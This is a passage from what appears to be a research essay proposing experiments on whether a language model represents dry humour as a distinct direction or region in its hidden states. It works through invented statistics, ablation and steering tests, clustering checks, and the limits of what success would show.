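To see how the first row would work, consider some invented numbers. Suppose the probe has an AUROC of 0.88 on new topics, compared with 0.61 for word counts, and does about equally well on understatement, mock solemnity and deadpan absurdity. On a scale where the average difference between overt jokes and plain replies has length 4, $T$ is 1.5 over the 80 held-out events. The contrasts vary a lot between events, with a standard deviation of 4 along $\hat c$. The shuffled values of $T$ then have a standard deviation of

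$$\sqrt{\frac{4^2 + 1.5^2}{80}} \approx 0.48$$

so about 95% of them lie between −0.94 and 0.94, and 1.5 is well outside that range.

Suppose also that when a model is asked for dry humour, readers normally call 68% of its replies dry. The figure falls to 31% when researchers remove the extra direction, but only to 64% when they remove a formality direction of the same size. Overt jokes and restrained answers remain as good as before. Adding the joking and restraint vectors together makes 35% of replies dry, and adding the extra direction as well raises this to 60%. All the results in this invented case favour a component specific to dry humour.

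If $T$ had been 0.3, the result would fit joking plus restraint, but it would be rather weak evidence. With 80 events that vary this much, the test would miss a true value of 1.25, which is nearly a third of the whole effect of joking, about one time in five. It would miss smaller values more often. Halving the smallest effect the test can reliably detect would take four times as many held-out events, or 320.

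### A region or only a direction?

A region could exist without a specific component, and a component without a region, so the region needs its own test.

One possible test is whether the nearest neighbours of a dry reply are also dry. *Beyond Generative Decoding* (2026) did this for sentiment in video clips, which people had rated from −3 to 3. The average difference in rating between a clip and its ten nearest neighbours was 0.95, compared with 1.90 when the ratings were shuffled. But the study also found a smooth gradient from negative to positive, so we should expect similar neighbours even if sentiment is a direction rather than a region.

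In the five-version set, the nearest neighbours of the dry laptop reply would probably be the other four laptop replies, so researchers would have to subtract each event's average state and count only neighbours from other events. They would also need to check that the replies in a cluster don't just share a template. When Zangari and Marcuzzo plotted the hidden states of RoBERTa, an older language model, the puns formed clusters that often matched stock patterns such as "Old … never die". A convincing dry humour cluster would have to include different writers, topics and kinds of joke.

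A stricter test is to choose a centre and a radius from the fitting topics and count how many held-out replies fall inside. The threshold should be fixed in advance, for instance at least 80% of the dry replies and no more than 10% of any other version. In thousands of dimensions, distances mostly reflect differences unrelated to tone, so it makes sense to measure them only in the four-dimensional space that the five version averages span. The resulting region is bounded only in those four dimensions, so finding it supports a weaker claim than finding a ball in the full latent space.

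Several results would count against even this weaker kind of region. The held-out dry replies might be spread along a line from plain to very dry with no gaps, which would suggest a direction. They might form separate groups for understatement and absurdity, in which case there could be several regions but no single one for dry humour. Sarcastic replies might fall inside the region as often as dry ones. The model's replies might also keep getting drier as researchers steer its hidden states through the region's supposed centre and out the other side, which would mean that the boundary doesn't correspond to anything in the tone.

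### What success would leave open

Even if every test succeeded, the extra direction might represent something that only accompanies dry humour in these texts. A likely candidate is a mismatch between a serious danger and mild wording. Somebody with a broken leg who sincerely says that it hurts a little creates a similar mismatch without joking. The restrained versions only partly control for this, because "might not start tomorrow" is milder than the plain reply but still close to the truth. Adding a sixth version with sincere but extreme understatement would help.

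The result would also apply only to short English replies in one model, and mainly to the dry jokes that most readers recognised. A longer reply might need several restrained paragraphs with a joke in only one of them, and the experiment wouldn't show how a model produces that.

The experiment also could not show that a model "knows what it is getting into". The writers deliberately mention the risk to the laptop in every version, so researchers can't use these texts to test whether dryness makes a model leave out warnings. They would have to let the model answer freely, count the missing warnings, and check whether the model's state before the first word predicts the omissions better than the question and the tone of the answer do.
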